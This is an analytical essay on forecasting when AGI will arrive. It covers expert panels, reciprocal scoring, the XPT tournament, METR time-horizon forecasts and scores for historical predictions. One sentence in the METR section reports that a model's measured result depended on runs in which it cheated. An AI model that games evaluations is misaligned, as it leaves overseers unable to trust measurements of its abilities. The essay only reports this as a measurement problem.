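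Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then gave dates assuming this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates apply only if the panel does come to agree, so the overall probabilities are lower:

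| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so 2050 is several years too early to report as the experts' even-odds date. The chance does not reach 90% before 2100.

Even the corrected figures may not match any one expert's view, because each combines two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts give the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and then the probability that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The first answers 100% and 10%, which gives an overall 10% chance by 2050. The second answers 80% and 50%, which gives 40%, and the third answers 30% and 90%, which gives 27%. Multiplying the median answers, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median of the experts'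 overall probabilities is 27%. To score the panel, an analyst should multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

The panel's vote is a sensible way to settle whether AGI has arrived, since people already disagree about it. But the panel might not agree until years after the system exists, so forecasters probably give later dates than they would if asked about the system itself. The institute also plans to run the panel only until 2028, so forecasters have to imagine what a similar group would say in 2050 or 2090.

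### When a vote share is mistaken for a probability

Questions about what other people will say are easy to misread, as the panel's first report showed. In 2025 panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert forecast that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

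A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that a vote share is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure both answer 30%.

An expert's probability for a scenario can be far from the vote share they expect it to receive. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but thinks that 70% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected vote share is then 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 18%. A reader can't recover the 5% from the 18% without the other two figures. Reality may also fall well short of the scenario that matches it best, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that AI has done everything the scenario describes, such as curing cancer.

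The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One survey respondent admitted misdescribing the question too, and took this as a sign that it was too confusing to be useful.

The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake. It still relies on the panel's opinion, but respondents estimate the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't.

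### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each

Statisticians separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts with the law of total variance:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts.

If one economist forecasts growth of 2% and another forecasts 4%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average variance of their forecasts is 1 and the variance between their means is also 1. Individual uncertainty and disagreement therefore each make up half of the total variance.

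A team of researchers did this calculation with forecasts of the US economy that economists and AI specialists made between October 2025 and February 2026. Their results are in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows give a rough version for AI dates, which compares the median respondents' 10% to 90% range with the middle 70% of people's 50% dates. This version uses Adamczewski's raw fixed-probabilities answers and a logarithmic scale.

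| Forecast | Each expert's own uncertainty | Disagreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 73% | 27% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 86% | 14% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 48% | 52% |
| Years until AI can do all tasks | about 50% | about 50% |
| Years until AI can do all occupations | about 10% | about 90% |

For the economy, most of the spread in forecasts comes from each expert's own stated uncertainty. Disagreement between experts accounts for more of the spread at longer range, and it exceeds individual uncertainty for the labour force in 2050, which depends heavily on how AI affects work. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to drop between 10% and 30% of the AI specialists' forecasts, depending on the outcome.

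The AI rows are much less exact, since they combine medians from different people into one typical respondent. Still, the difference for occupations is too large to be an artifact of this method. Economists share a long record of past growth, which probably pulls their central forecasts together, while people forecasting AGI have no past arrivals to draw on.

A single expert's range can be honest and still miss most of the spread of informed opinion. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. The experts don't seem fully aware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when AI will be able to do all tasks, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

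Experts can disagree widely even on questions with a clearer answer. In the panel's 2025 forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, while another quarter gave at most 30%.

### Questions for an expert who says "5 to 50 years"

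An interviewer can ask one person about things a survey has to leave to chance. If an expert says at the end of 2026 that AGI will take "5 to 50 years", six questions are enough to turn that answer into a forecast an analyst can score.

1. **"What exactly has to happen, and who will decide that it has?"** The change from tasks to occupations moved the median by 69 years. Even similar definitions differ: a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, where the 2016 survey had asked about every task. The interviewer should also ask whether the forecast assumes that nothing slows AI down. Suppose the expert adopts the panel's definition of AGI, accepts the majority view of a named group of judges and makes no assumption about slowdowns.

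2. **"How likely is it that this never happens?"** The survey had to replace "never" with 100 million years, and the panel's 80% is easy to overlook when people quote its dates. The expert says 10%. All later answers should include this possibility, so that nobody has to multiply afterwards.

3. **"How likely is it within 5 years? How likely is it to take more than 50, or never happen?"** These questions use the expert's own dates, so the interviewer doesn't suggest new ones. They also give the coverage, which laboratory tests suggest a listener would guess badly. The interviewer shouldn't mention examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which such examples lowered college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that the lower answers aren't necessarily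 better. The expert says 15% and 20%, so the range has 65% coverage.

4. **"By what year is there an even chance?"** Two ends leave the middle open, which is why McCarthy's range could imply anything from 10% to 53% by 2026. The expert says 2046.

5. **"What is the chance by 2036?"** This checks the answers in the other format, since people who name a year and people who name a probability disagree by a factor of two. A smooth curve through the earlier answers gives about 30%, but the expert says 20%. The interviewer points out the conflict, and the expert settles on 25%. No respondent in the 2023 survey could do this, because each person saw only one format.

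6. **"Here is the whole curve. Is there anything in it you don't believe?"** Survey respondents never saw the curves that the team fitted to their answers. The expert can still move any of the numbers, and the interviewer then records the final version with its date.

The expert's forecast is now 15% by the end of 2031, 25% by 2036, 50% by 2046 and 80% by 2076, with 10% on "never". An analyst who had treated "5 to 50 years" as an 80% range would have put the median in 2042 and the chance by 2031 at 10%. The forecast can first be scored at the end of 2031. If the judges haven't declared AGI by then, the expert's logarithmic score will be −ln(0.85), or 0.16.

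## Testing long-range forecasters before the event

An expert who gives AGI a 15% chance by the end of 2031 has to wait five years for a first score, and even then a censored score shows almost nothing about the far end of the range. Researchers have looked for ways to judge forecasters sooner, such as comparing their forecasts with another group's, scoring them on questions that resolve within a year or two, and checking whether their revisions make sense.

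### Predicting what another group will say

In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with good track records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can settle in time, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for the truth, their best strategy is to aim for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the "stable Schelling point" in that case, meaning the answer people settle on without talking to each other.

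Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Each gave five quantiles per question. One group competed for $100 bonuses for accuracy, a second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that a lottery would decide the bonuses. The table shows the typical error of people's best guesses in standardised units, where lower is better.

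| Group | What earned the bonus | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 433 participants | Luck | −0.34 |
| 428 participants | Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| 423 participants | Matching the real outcome | −0.53 |
| 17 superforecasters | Matching the real outcome | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and both did better than people with no reason to try. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate accurate best guesses.

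The experiment is weaker evidence for AI dates. The superforecasters were themselves competing to match the real outcome, so the people predicting their answers were indirectly predicting that outcome too. That link to the outcome is missing for a question about 2060. The experiment also didn't test whether people gave honest ranges. It scored the full set of quantiles by adding up the squared distance from each quantile to the outcome, which isn't a proper score. If the outcome is 75 degrees, someone who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a penalty of 1,125, while someone who writes 80 five times gets 125. The measure therefore penalises people for honestly reporting a wide range.

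### The objection that it rewards agreement

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer from the others loses the prize. If everybody knows that Anna always does the careful work, only the careful answer is stable. The other remedies are to recruit people who value their reputations, reward good written arguments, and keep group membership secret so that friends can't collude.

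Careful forecasters can still converge on the wrong date if they share a starting point. Suppose everyone has read a famous forecast that puts AGI in 2050, and one forecaster's private research points to 2034. This forecaster trusts both equally and so believes 2042. If the other group's members also give equal weight to the famous date and their own research, their median should be about 2046, so the forecaster scores best by saying 2046. But the others can reason in the same way, which moves the best answer to 2048, then 2049, and eventually to 2050, at which point nobody's research affects the answer. A forecaster who cared as much about being right as about winning the prize for matching the other group's median would stop at about 2045. The model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids the problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared view, which is implausible for people who follow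 AI.

Private information causes a similar difficulty. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That argument holds for an untranslated article, but not for confidential results inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. Reciprocal scoring would reward the company's employees for leaving those results out of their forecasts.

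### The tournament's AI dates

The largest use of reciprocal scoring on AI dates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts over four stages. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

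One question asked when a single publicly known AI system would meet four conditions: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. This is a much lower bar than transformative AI. The participants gave 90% ranges:

| Group | People | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
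|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

A lognormal fitted to only the two ends of each range, counting in years from 2022, has a median of about 2058 for the superforecasters and 2045 for the experts. Both are within two years of the medians the groups gave. But as with the panel's AGI dates, perhaps no individual superforecaster held the range of 2035 to 2120.

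If reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, forecasts should have converged during the tournament. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates did fall by 38%, but they may have persuaded each other, which the tournament was designed to encourage. Among the AI experts, the standard deviation rose by 35%. This is evidence against the idea that the scoring forced everyone to agree, though nine experts are too few to settle the question.

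Forecasts can be checked for consistency before their outcomes are known. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and for the probability of such growth by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. But the experts' median answers were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and the superforecasters' were 3.8% and 3%. If everyone had answered consistently, the medians would not have been lower for 2100, so some people must have contradicted themselves. The survey did not pay participants for accuracy. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13% by 2070, to AI that can cheaply replace human labour.

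### Questions that resolve soon

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those outcomes with the forecasts. Three of these questions were about AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (understanding long texts). A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress on all four.

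| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this assumes the four outcomes were independent. They weren't, because better language models caused all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are more like 2 or 4 to 1.

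The experts' greater accuracy on AI might be misleading, because they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts' advantage on AI, where technology moved fast, therefore seems to reflect a general expectation of rapid change more than better judgement.

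Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasters, but still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

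The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025 has underestimated AI in the same way. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five and the earlier models had solved three between them, so solving two more problems was enough to reach the panel's forecast for 2030.

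### Forecasts of METR's task horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. These forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate from 2019 to 2025.

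On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the growth the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

As of November, the forecast appears to have been far too low. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is the length at which they succeed half the time, their 80% horizon can be estimated using the ratio between the two horizons for GPT-5. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5. Applying that ratio to a 40-hour week gives an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, while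 extending the May measurement at the recent rate of doubling gives about 11 hours. Both estimates are at least twice the panel's forecast. The panel's experts had also put the even-odds date for an 8-hour horizon at 2030, which may turn out to be about four years late.

Forecasters who follow the measurements closely were surprised too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% quantile of 15 hours and an 80% quantile of 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Forecasts can also be too high. One curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, as a reader of the *tdko's Shortform* post noted that year, but it was still only about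 3 hours in May 2026.

These questions resolve quickly, but the measurements used to resolve them are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Cotra's whole range, so a measurement that imprecise can't show whether the forecast was right. The test itself also changes, so a forecast of the horizon is partly a forecast of METR's methods. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models on the new set. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

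A doubling of an AI's time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

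### Does skill on benchmarks carry over to arrival dates?

There is some reason to think that short-range forecasts can help test long-range ones. The experts in the tournament gave higher probabilities to fast benchmark progress than the superforecasters did, and they also gave an earlier date for advanced AI (2046, compared with the superforecasters' 2060). If each group's belief about the pace of AI shaped both of its answers, then evidence against the superforecasters' benchmark forecasts is also evidence against their date.

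But the wait for transformative AI depends on the distance left as well as the speed, and benchmark questions mostly test forecasts of the speed. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 20 steps remain and that AI takes one a year. If AI turns out to take two a year, the wait falls from 20 years to 10. If the forecaster also concludes that benchmarks are easier than they looked and that 30 steps remain, the wait is 15 years. Ord points out that nobody knows how many benchmarks are left, and that is true even of people who forecast the next one perfectly. Faisal also reports that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

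In one direct test, the institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. This result may not apply to arrival dates, which are a different question, but it means that an analyst can't identify the right long-term view by looking at who was most accurate in the short term.

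The *AI 2027* team has tried to use short-run results to adjust forecast arrival dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the team's scenario with events and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the team later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The estimate also depended on the method, because averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even at the time.

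In November 2026 the same team estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor that its scenario did not reach until five months later. This put progress ahead of the scenario, although it had been behind on the summer's metrics. Both results may be right, since they measure different things, but if so, a forecaster's record on one is an uncertain guide to the other.

The tournament's next large test comes in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written widely about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which group was right.

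### Whether the revisions drift

A forecaster's changes of mind can reveal errors long before the event. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 but is 80% sure that the coming year's news will raise this to 50%. Then their forecast should already be at least 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* states the general rule that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their updates.

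The rule concerns the average revision, which can differ from the most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving in each year, given no arrival so far. The chance that it arrives within 14 years is then 51%. If a year passes without arrival, the chance for the same deadline falls to 49%, and if it arrives during that year, the chance rises to 100%. The forecaster has a 95% chance of revising downwards each year until arrival, but is still coherent because the rare large rise offsets the many small falls on average.

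The same forecaster's median arrival date is always about 14 years away, so it moves one year later every year. A median that keeps moving later is therefore not in itself a sign of a mistake. The test should use the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but most published histories of AI timelines track medians.

#### Metaculus

According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of AGI moved from around 2070 in 2020 to around 2030 in 2024. In February 2026, the site's forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than a year before.

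That fall is surprising, but a coherent forecaster could have made it honestly after seeing something as unexpected as the success of large language models. Suppose the 2020 forecast gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2033. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%, because otherwise the average of the later probabilities would be above 10%. If the forecaster starts at 5%, the limit is one in ten.

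The gradual pace of the change in forecasts is more suspicious than its size. Someone who learns one surprising fact should change their forecast once, by the full amount. If forecasts move in one direction over four years, either there was a new surprise every year or forecasters were slow to react to old ones. Both are plausible for AI in those years.

The Metaculus median can also move because the crowd's members change. If 50 people say 2070 and 150 newcomers who are excited about AI then say 2030, the median moves 40 years earlier although nobody has revised a forecast. The revision test therefore applies cleanly only to one person or a fixed group.

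#### The AI Futures team

Kokotajlo and Lifland are better subjects for the test because they are named individuals who publish their reasons. Both moved their medians for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in METR's time horizons and the impressive performance of Opus 4.6. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August moved the dates slightly earlier still.

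The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI good enough to replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The cause was an assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. The AI Futures team translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

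That counts as a clear miss for the models, but its size depends on METR's rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and the models would have done much better if the true speed was at the low end of that range. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

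Other forecasters' dates shifted in the same direction as this team's at about the same times. FutureSearch tracked the published dates of well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier from 2023 to 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These revisions are closer to one failure to anticipate the news than to a dozen separate ones, because the forecasters were all reacting to the same models and often to each other.

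#### What a one-way run can prove

A long run of revisions in one direction is evidence that a forecaster has been reacting too slowly, and each further revision that way strengthens it. If up and down were equally likely each time, five revisions in a row would all go the same way about 6% of the time. But a run isn't proof, because revisions needn't be equally likely in both directions, and a series of real surprises can all point the same way.

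A run of revisions in one direction does not show where the forecast will go next. Someone who saw the Metaculus date moving earlier in 2024 and expected this to continue would have been wrong about 2025. If past revisions show that a forecaster reacts too slowly, the forecaster should make one large correction now, after which the next revision would be as unpredictable as revisions should always be. The FutureSearch author reached this conclusion in April 2026, while admitting that they felt they knew which way the next change would go.

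Forecasters can also revise too much. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in the forecast add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 20%, that is 0.16. Someone whose yearly answers ran 20%, 45%, 20%, 50%, 25% and 60% would have a total of 0.40, two and a half times the limit, which suggests overreacting to news. An analyst could test the AI Futures team this way, since it publishes full distributions that give the probability for a fixed date at every update. The analyst would first have to allow for the team's switch in August to forecasts that assume no slowdown, because that switch could change the probability even if the team's views stayed the same.

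Neither check shows that a forecast is good. A forecaster who ignored all news and gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 every year would show no drift or excess movement until AGI arrived.

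## Past AI timeline statements scored by each method

An analyst can check a forecaster's revisions without knowing when AI arrives. The oldest AI forecasts are at least half a century old, so an analyst can also score them on what has happened so far. This section applies the same tests to ten statements made from 1960 to 2025. It scores each statement under three assumptions: AI arrives at the end of 2026, it has not arrived by then, or it arrives in 2050. The forecasters had different thresholds in mind, so "arrival" means reaching the threshold that each forecaster used.

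### Ten statements and how to read them

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Simon gave no probability. If an analyst reads him as 90% sure and assumes a constant hazard, his forecast implies a 0.05% chance of no arrival by the end of 2026. Counting from 1965 raises that only to 0.09%.

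In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, to arrive in "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004.

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years dates from 1972, as does a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). About 27% of the scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

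The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean at 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the sceptic of the group, grades his own dated predictions every New Year. In 2018 he estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2200.

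According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both gave a range of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in forecasts made in 2023. Bengio gave it as a 95% interval, and Hinton was less confident. An analyst could read Dario Amodei's early 2025 forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 95% chance by the end of 2030.

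Where a forecaster gave a range without stating its coverage, the table treats it as an 80% interval with equal tails. The probability box is for arrival by the end of 2026.

| Statement | Dates | Probability attached | Contains 2026? | Contains 2050? | Box for arrival by end of 2026 | What an IPCC author could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | By 1980 | 90%, assumed | No | No | 90–100% | Confidence only |
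| Good, 1970 | 1984–2004 | 80%, assumed | No | No | 90–100% | Confidence only |
| McCarthy, 1972 | 1977–2472 | 80%, assumed | Yes | Yes | 10–90% | Evidence and agreement only |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | 1992 and 2022 | 27% and 58% of people | No range | No range | 58–100% | Low agreement |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 80%, assumed | Yes | No | 10–90% | Confidence only |
| Legg, 2009 | 2018–2036 | 90%, stated | Yes | No | 5–95% | "Very likely", low confidence |
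| Brooks, 2018 | 2200 | 50%, stated | No range | No range | 0–50% | 50% by 2200, low confidence |
| Bengio, 2023 | 2028–2043 | 95%, stated | No | No | 0–2.5% | "Very likely", low confidence |
| Hinton, 2023 | 2028–2043 | 80%, assumed | No | No | 0–10% | Confidence only |
| Amodei, 2025 | By 2030 | 95%, assumed | Yes | No | 0–50% | Confidence only |

Most people judge old predictions by simple containment, and only McCarthy's statement passes that test for both dates. The test also scores all misses the same. If AI arrived at the end of 2026, Bengio's range would start two years too late and Simon's deadline would be 46 years too early, but both would count as equally wrong.

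The IPCC column shows how little these experts committed themselves to. It doesn't rank them, because the IPCC's rules cover what a forecaster may claim, not whether the claim came true. Legg, Brooks and Bengio are the only individuals who attached a probability to their dates. "Low confidence" is fair for Legg because informed people disagreed with him at the time. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed, and said the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum was one who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, machine learning and computing trends together had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect.

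### A baseline from the same day

A forecast made in 1960 is scored on 66 years without transformative AI and one made in 2023 on only three, so their raw scores can't be compared. An analyst can instead compare each forecast's score with that of a simple formula applied on the same date. If the expert doesn't score better than the formula, the score shows no benefit from the expert's knowledge.

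*Forecasting thread AI timelines* includes one contributor's heuristic that gave quartiles of 21.3, 64 and 192 years for the wait until AGI. These are one third, one and three times the age of the field in 2020, which was 64 years counting from 1956. They fit a continuous version of Laplace's rule of succession, in which a field that is *T* years old has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of not reaching AGI within another *t* years. The median wait therefore always equals the field's age.

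The rule is crude: applied in 1960, it gives even odds of human-level AI by 1964, which is hard to take seriously. But it requires no knowledge of AI, anyone can recompute it for any date, and its long tail means that no outcome can prove it completely wrong.

The next table compares the two. The interval score needs the same coverage for every statement, so each is converted to an 80% range by fitting a curve to it. For example, Legg's 90% range of 2018 to 2036 becomes an 80% range of about 2020 to 2034. Simon's and Brooks's curves assume a constant hazard, and the others are lognormal. The shares in Michie's poll are treated as one person's probabilities. The interval columns show the statement's score, then the baseline's after a slash, and lower is better. The odds columns come from the logarithmic score. "2.2 for" means the outcome favours the statement over the baseline by 2.2 to 1.

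| Statement | Arrival 2026: years | Arrival 2026: logs | Arrival 2026: odds | No arrival by end of 2026: odds | Arrival 2050: years | Arrival 2050: logs | Arrival 2050: odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 479 / 336 | 15.0 / 10.5 | 14 against | 114 against | 719 / 576 | 18.1 / 13.6 | 124 against |
| Good | 240 / 124 | 5.9 / 4.4 | 5.7 against | 62 against | 480 / 124 | 9.4 / 4.4 | 126 against |
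| McCarthy | 495 / 142 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 1.3 for | 2.1 for | 495 / 142 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 1.5 for |
| Michie's poll | 159 / 142 | 2.9 / 4.4 | 1.9 for | 1.7 for | 159 / 142 | 2.9 / 4.4 | 2.1 for |
| Vinge | 25 / 329 | 1.1 / 4.4 | 2.2 for | 3.4 against | 225 / 329 | 5.4 / 4.4 | 3.4 against |
| Legg | 14 / 471 | 0.9 / 4.4 | 6.3 for | 1.9 against | 185 / 471 | 6.2 / 4.4 | 14 against |
| Brooks | 774 / 551 | 15.5 / 4.4 | 3.4 against | 1.1 for | 577 / 551 | 3.1 / 4.4 | 2.1 against |
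| Bengio | 43 / 640 | 8.4 / 13.5 | 12 against | 1.04 for | 122 / 596 | 6.3 / 4.4 | 9.4 against |
| Hinton | 35 / 640 | 6.5 / 13.5 | 1.5 for | 1.03 for | 85 / 596 | 4.4 / 4.4 | 1.5 against |
| Amodei | 3 / 660 | 1.1 / 17.7 | 21 for | 1.2 against | 212 / 604 | 17.3 / 4.4 | Over 100,000 against |

In Vinge's row, his fitted curve gives about 1.6% a year to arrival at the end of 2026 and the 1993 baseline gives 0.76%, so arrival then would favour Vinge by 2.2 to 1. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the odds favour the baseline by 3.4 to 1, because the baseline puts 53% on later years and Vinge puts 15%.

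### Which results hold up

Simon and Good do worse than the baseline in every column. No other statement has the same verdict throughout.

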